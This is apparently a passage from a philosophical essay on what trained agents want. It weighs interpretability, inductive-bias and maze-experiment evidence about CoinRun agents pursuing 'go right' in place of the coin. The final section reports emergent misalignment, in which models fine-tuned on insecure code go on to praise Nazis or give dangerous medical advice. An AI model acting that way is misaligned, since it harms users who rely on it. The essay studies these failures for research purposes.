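This reply works only if we know what the variables in the algorithm stand for. A variable called "probability of winning" might represent something else, and a trained network has no variable names. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence, judging an agent's behaviour against both its internal beliefs and the true state of its environment.

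### Uncertainty about a fact and what makes it a fact

A prior expresses an observer's uncertainty. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probabilities subjective and say that they reflect the observer's biases and background knowledge. Two people with different priors can watch the same agent, reason correctly and still disagree about what it probably wants. For Lewis, eligibility is part of what makes the agent want one thing and not another, and it isn't relative to an observer.

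The difference shows when two goals are tied. An observer who gives "coin" and "right" a probability of one half each can reasonably conclude that the agent has one of these goals, without knowing which. On Lewis's theory, if the goals are still tied given all the facts, the agent's goal is indeterminate, because there is nothing further to know.

Lewis's theory contains a prior, the function C, but it belongs to the subject. Under the principle of charity, we attribute to Mary a prior on which green emeralds are more probable than grue ones, and on Weatherson's interpretation this is how naturalness enters the theory. Her prior is about emeralds, whereas the observer's prior in the CoinRun example is about the agent being watched.

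Someone who accepts Lewis's theory could still use a prior like the one in the example. An observer who has seen only a few levels doesn't know all of the agent's dispositions, and might leave a one in a thousand chance that some hidden cue makes it fetch coins before deployment. This is ordinary uncertainty about what training produced, and further tests could reduce it. But it would be a mistake to keep that probability after establishing that the two goals fit equally well in every possible level. Imagine 1,025 identical networks with identical histories and surroundings. If the ten bits represented a frequency, we should expect one of these networks to want coins until deployment, despite being no different from the others. On Lewis's theory, they must all have the same goal, and none of them wants coins until deployment.

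## Naturalness as what the trained network represents

The ranking of "reach the coin" and "go right" depended on whether we counted terms in the language of the game program, the pixels or physics. We could avoid choosing a language ourselves by taking the vocabulary from the agent. On this proposal, a goal is more eligible the more briefly we can state it in terms of features that the trained network represents and uses. This kind of naturalness is network-relative, so the same property could be natural for one agent and unnatural for another.

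The proposal deals neatly with "coight", the invented word for coin until deployment and right afterwards. Before, we could keep that word out of the vocabulary only by judging it unreasonable. Now we can ask whether anything in the network corresponds to it. Nothing on the screen shows whether deployment has begun, so no state of the network can track deployment, and we can't state the switching goal in the network's terms. (Someone could still give a gerrymandered description of an ordinary feature, so it is a further question whether a measure like this can fix what anything in the network is about.)

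The network supplies only the vocabulary. A goal still has to fit the agent's behaviour.

### Information and use

We need a way to tell what a network represents. According to Chalmers, most theories of how inner states get their content rely on one or both of two principles. By the information principle, a state represents something if it correlates with that thing under the relevant conditions. For example, some neurons represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are in view. By the use principle, a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

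Each principle suggests a test. To test for information, we record a state in many situations and check whether it tracks the feature. To test for use, we change the state and check whether the behaviour changes as it would if the feature had changed. Chalmers describes researchers who did both with a network that had learned the board game Othello. They trained a classifier, called a probe, to read from the network's activity whether a given square held a black tile. When they altered the activity so that it corresponded to a white tile, the network made moves more suitable for a white tile.

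Information alone is a weak test of what a state represents, and its result depends on which conditions we count as relevant. Some theories count the conditions in which the system learned, and others count its present conditions. A state that responds only to a coin and a wall together would pass the test in the training levels but fail it once the coins were moved.

A state can pass both tests without being a desire. Researchers found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. So the feature plausibly represents the bridge, but it would be odd to conclude that the model wanted the bridge. Chalmers points out that current methods for finding features don't obviously extend to goals. The proposal is compatible with this, because it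 uses features only as words for stating goals.

### Looking for the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and another, the "expert", with the coin in random places. They wanted to know whether the first agent could avoid goal misgeneralization by asking the expert for help. In one experiment, they used levels with moved coins to train a helper policy that decided at each step whether to use the first agent's move or the expert's. One version of the helper received the raw images, while the other received only the first agent's features from the last layer before the outputs.

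| What the helper received | Asked for help with the coin present | Asked for help with the coin absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw images | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| The first agent's features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The helper that received raw images consistently asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The helper that received the agent's internal features tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could decide whether and how far to jump. This was a good strategy for a helper that couldn't tell where the coin was, because many coins in its training levels lay on ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not capture the coin's existence.

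They had another reason to think so. They trained an anomaly detector on the same kind of features, recorded in ordinary levels, and made the agent ask for help whenever the detector flagged its features as unusual. They found no correlation between these requests and a coin appearing in the middle of a level.

All this is fairly good evidence that coins had little effect on that layer, but weaker evidence that the network didn't represent coins anywhere. A network can detect something in an early layer and discard it before the last layer if it makes no difference to the outputs. Early layers respond to simple patterns of colour, so they must carry some trace of a yellow disc.

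The test is also indirect, because a helper learns whatever earns it reward. Both helpers did better than the expert playing alone, and once the second had learned to ask near ledges, it had less reward to gain from detecting a faint trace of the coin. A more direct test would be to train a probe to predict from the same features whether a coin is in view, or to paint the coin out of an image and check whether the features change.

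In the second row of the table, the helper asked about half as often when a coin was present, which is puzzling if the features contain no information about the coin. The screens with coins may have differed in other ways. But if many coins lay on ledges, we might expect a helper that asks near ledges to ask more often when a coin was present. To settle this, we would need to compare screens that are identical except for the coin.

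When Trinh and colleagues' agent asked for help because it was uncertain which move to make, it usually did so at the right-hand wall and rarely at the coin. They suggest that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin to be found. That would require something in the agent to register whether a coin was there, which is hard to reconcile with their later conclusion. A simpler explanation is that the bare wall was unfamiliar. Touching the coin ended the level in training, so the agent had little or no experience of standing against a bare wall, and an unfamiliar screen might make it uncertain regardless of what it represents.

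They also blame the training algorithm, PPO, which they think fails to capture things not immediately relevant to reward. But they trained the expert with PPO too, and Langosco and colleagues used it to train the agents that learned to fetch moved coins. The coin was relevant to reward, but the first agent could collect it without detecting it, by running to the end.

### A CoinRun network with a coin feature

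Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had found a coin feature in a different CoinRun network. They trained it on an older version of the game for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues trained theirs. The third of its five convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns, had features that responded to buzzsaws, enemies and coins. Later layers seemed to contain mixtures that were hard to decipher. If Trinh and colleagues' network was organised in the same way, they were looking where a coin feature would be hard to find.

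The coin feature also influenced the critic's estimates of future reward. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the network misclassified it as a coin. The critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

So in ordinary levels the coin feature passed the information test, and it passed the use test for the critic. It is less clear whether the feature affected the agent's moves, because Hilton and colleagues edited their network to blind it to buzzsaws and to enemies moving left, but not to coins. After the buzzsaw edit, the agent lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, compared with 0.37% before. With the original network and invisible buzzsaws, it lost 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. If networks also detect coins in several ways, failing to find one coin feature doesn't show that a network can't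 detect coins.

Even a clear effect on the critic is hard to interpret, because coins and long walls both appeared at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same total in ordinary levels, but a coin on a ledge with no wall nearby would add 1% in the first case and 3% in the second.

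When other researchers later tested this published network with moved coins, it ran past the coins. A network can therefore have a coin feature and still ignore coins. Langosco and colleagues traced which pixels most affected their own network's critic and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. These networks differ in design, training length and game version, so we can't combine the results into one answer about "the" CoinRun agent.

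### Looking for rightward position

The network also has little information with which to represent "go right", even though that goal fits the behaviour. The screen normally keeps the agent at its centre, and the network has no memory. In the middle of a level, a single image therefore carries almost no information about how far right the agent has come, so no state of the network can track the agent's horizontal position there. The image is informative mainly near the ends of the level, where a boundary comes into view.

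Rightward movement is easier to detect. Hilton and colleagues found features that responded to the velocity patch in the corner of the older version's screen. Their coin feature was also active when the patch was white, which meant the agent was running right at full speed, but the network could distinguish the patch from a coin by where on the screen the activity was. The newer version has no such patch, so a single image shows movement only through cues such as how the game draws the agent.

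The network has an output for the button that moves the agent right. Increasing this output makes the agent go right, so it trivially passes the use test. But the output doesn't track anything in the level the way a coin feature tracks coins.

The count depends on whether outputs are part of the vocabulary. If they are, "go right" may need only one term, but so does "press the right-hand button", which is arguably the more accurate description of that output, and so does pressing any other button. If we exclude outputs, we can hardly state "go right" at all, and the proposal favours "reach the wall" because the end of the level strongly affects the critic. We then have to reject that answer because of the agent's behaviour, since it went straight through the permeable wall every time it got there.

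The second way of counting assumes that an agent must represent its goal. Chalmers mentions a version of the use principle that doesn't require this. On that version, a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also argue that goals need not be explicit inside an agent. They cite a study of mice whose brains encoded how far they had progressed through a task, and conclude that the mice didn't need to represent the goal itself to reach it. An agent that always goes right seems an even simpler case, because it needs to get past whatever is in front of it but doesn't need to represent being further right.

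### Cheese in a maze

The best evidence for goal features in a game-playing agent comes from another of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which they trained to reach cheese that was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined what the network did when the cheese was elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner divided, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the dividing point.

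About halfway through the network, activity is spread over 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. Eleven of these channels tracked the cheese. To test whether the network used them, Mini and colleagues replaced their activity with activity recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been zero.

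Changing one of the 32,768 activations in that layer could also steer the agent. Setting a point in one cheese channel to a high value often made the agent head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any of these edits, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

Cheese therefore passes both tests, although its representation is spread out and imprecise. "Reach the cheese" should then be highly eligible for this agent, yet the agent went elsewhere in more than a quarter of the mazes. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals depending on the context. We could also say that it wants both the cheese and the corner, and is more attracted to the cheese when it is nearby. Either way, we learned from the cheese feature how to state one of the agent's goals, but not whether it had others.

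(It isn't clear how far this generalises. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up on an agent that collects keys in a fixed order, calls replication in other games and network designs the most critical target for future work.)

More recently, researchers have decoded plans as well as targets from agents' internal states. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using probes to find what looked like plans inside a game-playing agent, then changing the agent's internal state to make it form and carry out worse ones. This is evidence that the agent uses the information the probes found, but the same plan can serve more than one goal.

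The two tests can also disagree. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an experiment in which a language model had to navigate a grid to a goal square. Probes could read the goal's approximate position from a single layer. But when the researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved, its choices changed only if they replaced the activity in every layer at once. A probe can evidently find information in a layer where changing it does not affect the model's choices.

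Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic about reading goals from inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that goals leave no common trace, because so many different arrangements can implement the same goal.

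That is a problem for anyone who wants a single goal detector for all networks. It is less of a problem for network-relative naturalness, under which we should expect each network to have its own vocabulary. Their classifiers also took raw weights as input, whereas Mini and colleagues studied one network's activity while it pursued a goal and confirmed their findings by changing that activity.

### More than one dictionary

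So far we have assumed that each network has one set of features. Researchers now often look for these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of features, called a dictionary, with only a few active at once. The one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, about 100 active at a time. Whether goals have definite lengths depends on whether the network has only one such dictionary.

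A language model's activity can be divided into features in more than one way. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

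The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain. But the features in larger dictionaries often turn out to be combinations of features from a smaller one, so using the largest dictionary available doesn't give us basic units either. Leask and colleagues recommend looking for better methods, or choosing a size that suits the task.

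A difference of this sort can reverse which of two goals is shorter. Suppose "go right" takes two terms in each of two dictionaries. The first dictionary has a single feature for coins, so "coin" takes one term and the coin goal is shorter. The second has separate features for coins against dark and light backgrounds, so "coin" becomes "dark-background coin or light-background coin", which takes three terms, and "go right" is shorter. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends distinguishing the form of a goal representation from its content. In these terms, the two dictionaries express the same content in different forms, and the proposal makes eligibility depend on the form.

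A defender can reply that the differences between dictionaries are mostly unimportant. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared many autoencoders and found that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild a model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually, but they aren't just noise, because different runs find the same small regions of the space of possible activity and divide them up differently.

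If the features relevant to an agent's goal are among the stable ones, the proposal may still work. If they aren't, we could try using the shared regions as the vocabulary, but a region doesn't determine how long a definition is. Suppose the activity varies within a plane. A pattern with coordinates (1, 1) needs two terms, one for each axis. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees within the same plane, the pattern lies along one of them, at a distance of √2 from the origin, and needs only one term.

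Small game-playing networks may be less troublesome than language models. The features that Hilton and colleagues found were close to single channels of the network, so the channels might provide a dictionary that nobody had to choose. But the researchers still had to decide how many features to extract, and whether to base them on the network's activity or on the effects of that activity on the critic. Features based on effects looked more important. This suggests a better version of the proposal that weights features by their effect on the agent's behavior, though we would then have to decide how to weigh that effect against brevity.

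One could also check dictionaries in cases where the right vocabulary is known. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a game in which an agent has to discover a hidden rule by trying moves. Because the researchers know the rule, they can check whether the agent's features match the concepts in it. That would show whether a method recovers concepts that people consider relevant. CoinRun is harder, because there we are trying to find out which concept is relevant.

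### If the coin feature is missing

Suppose future tests confirmed what Trinh and colleagues inferred, and found no coin feature in any layer of a CoinRun network, under any reasonable dictionary. On the proposal, "reach the coin" would then be ineligible as the agent's goal, and we should say that the agent doesn't want the coin. But someone who thinks the agent wants the coin but cannot see it would expect the feature to be missing, and would treat the result as confirming their view.

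The result does count against one form of the false-belief reading, on which the agent wants the coin and believes it is further right. We would expect an agent with that belief to have some state that represents the coin even when no coin is in view. A network with no coin feature has no such state, so it can neither perceive the coin nor have a belief about where it is. A defender of this reading would have to say that the agent wants coins without being able to represent them.

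People can want things they couldn't recognise. A patient may want the cure for her illness without knowing what it looks like, but she can think of it as the cure. The CoinRun network would need some comparable way to pick out the coin, perhaps as the thing that ends the level, and we could look for a feature that does this. Alternatively, a defender could say that the agent's surroundings and history help determine its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and they think cheese can still be its goal. By the same reasoning, the coin could be the goal of an agent that registers only the end of the level, because training rewarded coins. The proposal rejects both conclusions, since it allows only what the network itself represents.

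Behavioural tests of intention have the same problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses CoinRun to illustrate one such test, in which an agent intends an outcome only if it would change its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level behaves the same way when the coin is guaranteed, so by this test it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end when a coin is directly in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. The test assumes that the agent and the observer represent the environment in the same way. If the agent can't detect coins, it can't tell that one is guaranteed, and it would behave the same way whether or not it wanted the coin.

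In the study of the language model on a grid, the researchers used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map and checked its bad moves against it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the map had been accurate. The researchers could separate mistakes about the world from indifference to the goal because they had told the model which square to reach, so they could hold the goal fixed while they worked out its beliefs. We don't know the CoinRun agent's goal in advance, and a map with no coin on it would be consistent with both an agent that couldn't see coins and one that didn't care about them.

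## Naturalness as what training finds easy to learn

We could judge which of two goals is more natural by looking at how the network was trained, rather than by looking for a goal inside the finished network. The more natural goal would be the one that a network with a given architecture and training procedure learns more easily when both goals earn the same reward. In the original CoinRun training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level, and the trained agents went right. "Go right" would therefore be the more natural goal for that network and training procedure.

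We can apply this test without choosing a vocabulary or a dictionary of features, by repeating the training from different random starting points and counting how often each kind of agent comes out. The count depends on the procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expected substitute goals to be easier to learn than the intended one, either because they use features that the network's biases favour or because they reward the agent more often. For example, an agent that values moving right makes progress at every step, while one that values the coin gets it only once per level.

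But if our only evidence that a goal is easy to learn is that agents learned it, we can't explain why they learned it by saying it was easy. We need an independent account of which goals are easy for networks to learn.

### The simplicity bias

The best-known account is that neural networks favour simple functions. A network's weights determine a function from inputs to outputs, and many different settings of the weights give the same function. Suppose we pick the weights at random, and let P(f) be the probability that the resulting network computes the function f. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies a general bound to this probability:

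P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, making a function 10 bits more complex lowers the upper bound on its probability by a factor of 1,024. A simple function can also be improbable, because this is only an upper bound.

Researchers have tested this on functions small enough to write out in full. A function of three yes-or-no inputs has eight possible input combinations, so we can write it as a string of eight outputs. The strings 01010101 and 01100101 have the same number of 1s, but the first is simpler because it repeats. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which random networks favoured more compressible functions, even among those with the same proportion of 1s.

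Engineers don't pick weights at random, but *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarises evidence that random sampling is still a rough guide to what training finds. The more often a function appears among random networks that fit the training data perfectly, the more often ordinary training tends to find it.

This would explain why training seldom produces gerrymandered goals. Suppose the CoinRun screen had shown a clock. A network that went for coins before a certain hour and moved right afterwards would have to compute both policies and the condition for switching between them. On this account, such a network would be rare unless something in training rewarded the switch.

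The bound is less helpful for the two simple goals. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) notes that it has been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. The bound also depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, which is a problem for anyone who wants to define naturalness relative to a particular network.

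Later work attributes more of the bias towards simplicity to the network itself. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds a related bias in common architectures independently of gradient descent, the usual method of training. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues build on evidence that the bias comes from the ReLU, a standard component that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. They replaced it with components that favour more complex functions, and the new networks did better on several kinds of task, including some where networks usually rely on misleading shortcuts. On images, the best replacements were nearly identical to the ReLU. The training procedure can also contribute. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), keeping the weights small strongly favours functions with short programs.

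Calling any of this simplicity also raises a philosophical difficulty. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) observes that every method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring the length of descriptions, so every method favours simplicity on some measure. This is Goodman's point about grue again. The proposal can survive this difficulty, since it only needs some goals to be easier to learn than others. But we can't argue that the easy goals are natural because they are simple unless we have a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the network.

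### When more training changes the preference

What a network finds easiest can also change with the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as looking for the shortest description of its training examples. With N examples, the cost of a model p is

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that it wastes by predicting imperfectly. Suppose a rule about colour takes 50 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while a rule about shape takes 500 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and the shape rule is cheaper after that. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, where shape determined the right answer and colour only correlated with it. The networks' reliance on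 each feature followed the sequence that the theory predicts.

If both rules predict every training example perfectly, neither needs extra bits to correct errors, and no amount of further training data will make the learner switch. In the original CoinRun training, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so more levels like that could never have counted against "go right".

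Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive a similar trade-off for agents that learn from rewards. (This is Chris Elliott, not the philosopher who defends Lewis.) They give each region of possible weights a score, where lower is better:

F = n·G + λ·log n

Here n is the number of episodes, G is the regret, or how much less reward the policy gets than the best one, and λ is a measure of complexity that is low when many nearby settings of the weights do about as well. If two policies have the same regret, the odds in favour of the simpler one are roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 2, a thousand episodes give odds of a million to one. If their regrets differ, the policy with less regret is favoured once there are enough episodes.

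Elliott and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agents first moved up and left at random, then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese on the way if they could, and finally went straight for the cheese. Estimated complexity rose at each change. In the last stage it slowly fell again, although the policy hardly changed, so the estimate can't measure the goal alone. The theory also describes an idealised learner, and they say that nobody has worked out its exact relation to ordinary training.

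### Coloured shapes in a maze

Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young measured learned preferences on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They put agents in small mazes, each with an object such as a red cross, and rewarded them for reaching it. The 12 objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each object, then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy further on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents for the main analysis. Another 190 agents, trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, brought the total to 298.

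In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first over 100 episodes. They added green objects and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. An agent that had learned to reach red crosses might have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, and its training hadn't rewarded either choice over the other.

The agents still chose consistently. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between their scores. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The scores couldn't have predicted choices this well if the agents had behaved erratically with unfamiliar pairs, so it makes sense to ask what the agents preferred.

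Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on a red diamond favoured red more than diamonds. Preferences from earlier goals also persisted, so an agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the preference for that feature and inhibited a preference for the new one. An agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses therefore never developed a strong preference for crosses.

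### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict all these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces each network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Write each object as a list φ of ten 0s and 1s, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross.
2. Give the simulated agent ten latent variables, w, which all start at the same value. The value it places on an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table of numbers shared by all agents.
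3. Turn values into choices. If there is one object, the agent reaches it with probability Π = e^v / (1 + e^v). If there are two, it chooses between them, or reaches neither, in proportion to e^v for each object and 1 for neither.
4. Simulate training by adjusting w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases Π + τ·h(Π). The function h is largest when the agent is undecided, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first one left.
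5. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, adjust S, τ and the starting value to reduce the error, and repeat.

The fitted model uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted the favoured object 87.71% of the time, against 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that used both goals but not their order reached 87.10%, so order made only a small difference overall.

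The table S is hard to interpret by itself, but multiplying it by its transpose gives a table of similarities, SSᵀ. Training on one object raises the value of another in proportion to their similarity in this table. The diagonal entries show how strongly each feature drives generalisation: 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The other entries show how training on one feature affects another. The entry for crosses and rings is −1.5, so training on crosses makes rings less attractive.

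We can use these numbers to see why early goals persist. In the model, training on a goal stops changing anything once the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43. If the latent variables start at zero and each stage runs until it settles, the fitted similarities give these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
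| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. After training on red diamonds, a red cross is already worth 0.60 because it is red. The second stage only has to add the remaining 0.83, and part of that goes to red, so the cross shape ends up with a value of 0.36 instead of 0.97. Nothing in the second stage makes the agent give up diamonds.

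This is the closest anyone has come to measuring naturalness relative to a network. For Lewis, natural properties make things genuinely similar, and SSᵀ measures which things are similar for a certain kind of learner. But the researchers chose the list of features. It has no entry for "red in mazes with an even number of walls, and otherwise cross", so the model can't be used to compare a natural goal with a gerrymandered one. They also trained each agent from only one random starting point, so they couldn't tell how much of an agent's preference was due to chance.

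### The yellow gem

An earlier experiment seemed to show that colour matters more than shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem).

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. One problem was that the software shrank each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent received it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. When they built a simpler maze without this fault, most agents still preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

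They explain this by noting that the network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the green grid can see a green line but not a red line on a black background, so it goes for the gem instead of the red line. When the researchers offered a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, although their training had differed only in its random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. An agent's choice in this test also partly predicted its choice between the red line and the gem, accounting for 56% of the variation.

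For many of the agents, the learned target is better described as something like "bright in the green grid" than simply as yellow. That property is natural enough for a network with this input, but few people would have thought to list it.

The two maze experiments differ in too many ways for us to put the different results down to any one of them:

| | Yellow line and gem | Coloured shapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
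| Pictures | Shrunk to 64 pixels across, with textured backgrounds | 128 pixels across, with 16 for each cell |
| Colours | Yellow and red, which overlap in the red grid | Black, and red, blue and green, which each use one grid |
| Shapes | A thin line and a gem | Six shapes, including crosses and diamonds |
| Network | A larger design called IMPALA | A standard network with three convolutional layers |
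| History | One goal | One goal or two in turn |

Comparisons within each experiment are safer. Brown and Young kept the network fixed and changed the training history, which changed the agents' preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that the colour encoding and the random seed both matter. Neither pair varied the architecture, so we can't tell from these experiments how much depends on it. Brown and Young's agents followed shape after training on a red cross and colour after training on a red diamond, so we also shouldn't conclude that either feature is more natural in general.

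### Making the other goal win

Engineers can change which goal an agent ends up with. In *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues describe one way to do this, using a proprietary method of concept extrapolation. They first trained an agent with the coin always on the right. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared the new pictures with the old ones and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, one corresponding to getting to the right and the other to getting the coin. A person could look at a picture illustrating each hypothesis and pick the coin, which supplied one bit of information. The agent then trained on its own estimate of the reward for getting the coin.

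The agent pursuing the human-chosen goal reached the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 55.50% for a policy of always heading right. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses reached it in 65.42%. It is encouraging that the algorithm produced the two sensible goals, but a person chose between them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead changed which levels the agent trains on. Ordinary training maximises average reward, while minimax-regret training minimises the agent's largest regret in any level, where regret is the reward it misses. An adversary keeps choosing levels where the current agent misses the most reward. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary will choose levels with the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the agent observes the whole level, a policy whose largest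 regret is within ε of the smallest achievable also comes within ε of the highest possible reward on any mixture of the available levels.

In practice, the adversary has to find such levels and estimate the best possible reward in them. In one maze game, ordinary training kept producing agents that went to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while the minimax-regret methods worked when only 1% did. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

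Minimax-regret training needs the correct reward in levels where the two goals require different actions, so the goals no longer earn the same reward there. Concept extrapolation achieves something similar with an estimated reward and a human choice. Neither technique therefore shows that the coin or the cheese was already the easier goal to learn. To change which goal is easier when the rewards are equal, engineers would have to change something else, such as the network's components, the form of its input or its earlier training.

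### Narrow and general solutions in language models

A similar choice arises when engineers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If the examples all contain insecure code, the model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. In 2025, researchers found that models often behaved badly outside coding too, praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, and called this emergent misalignment. The narrow solution, being harmful in code but helpful elsewhere, resembles a gerrymandered goal because it uses a condition to join two unlike kinds of behaviour.

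Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and others as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. They also looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules. No run behaved much better than the others on other questions while fitting the training examples about as well. But the experiment used one model and one set of examples, and finding a narrow solution might take more than a new schedule.

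The general solution may be easy to learn partly because of what the model learned earlier, just as ease of learning depended on history in the mazes. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

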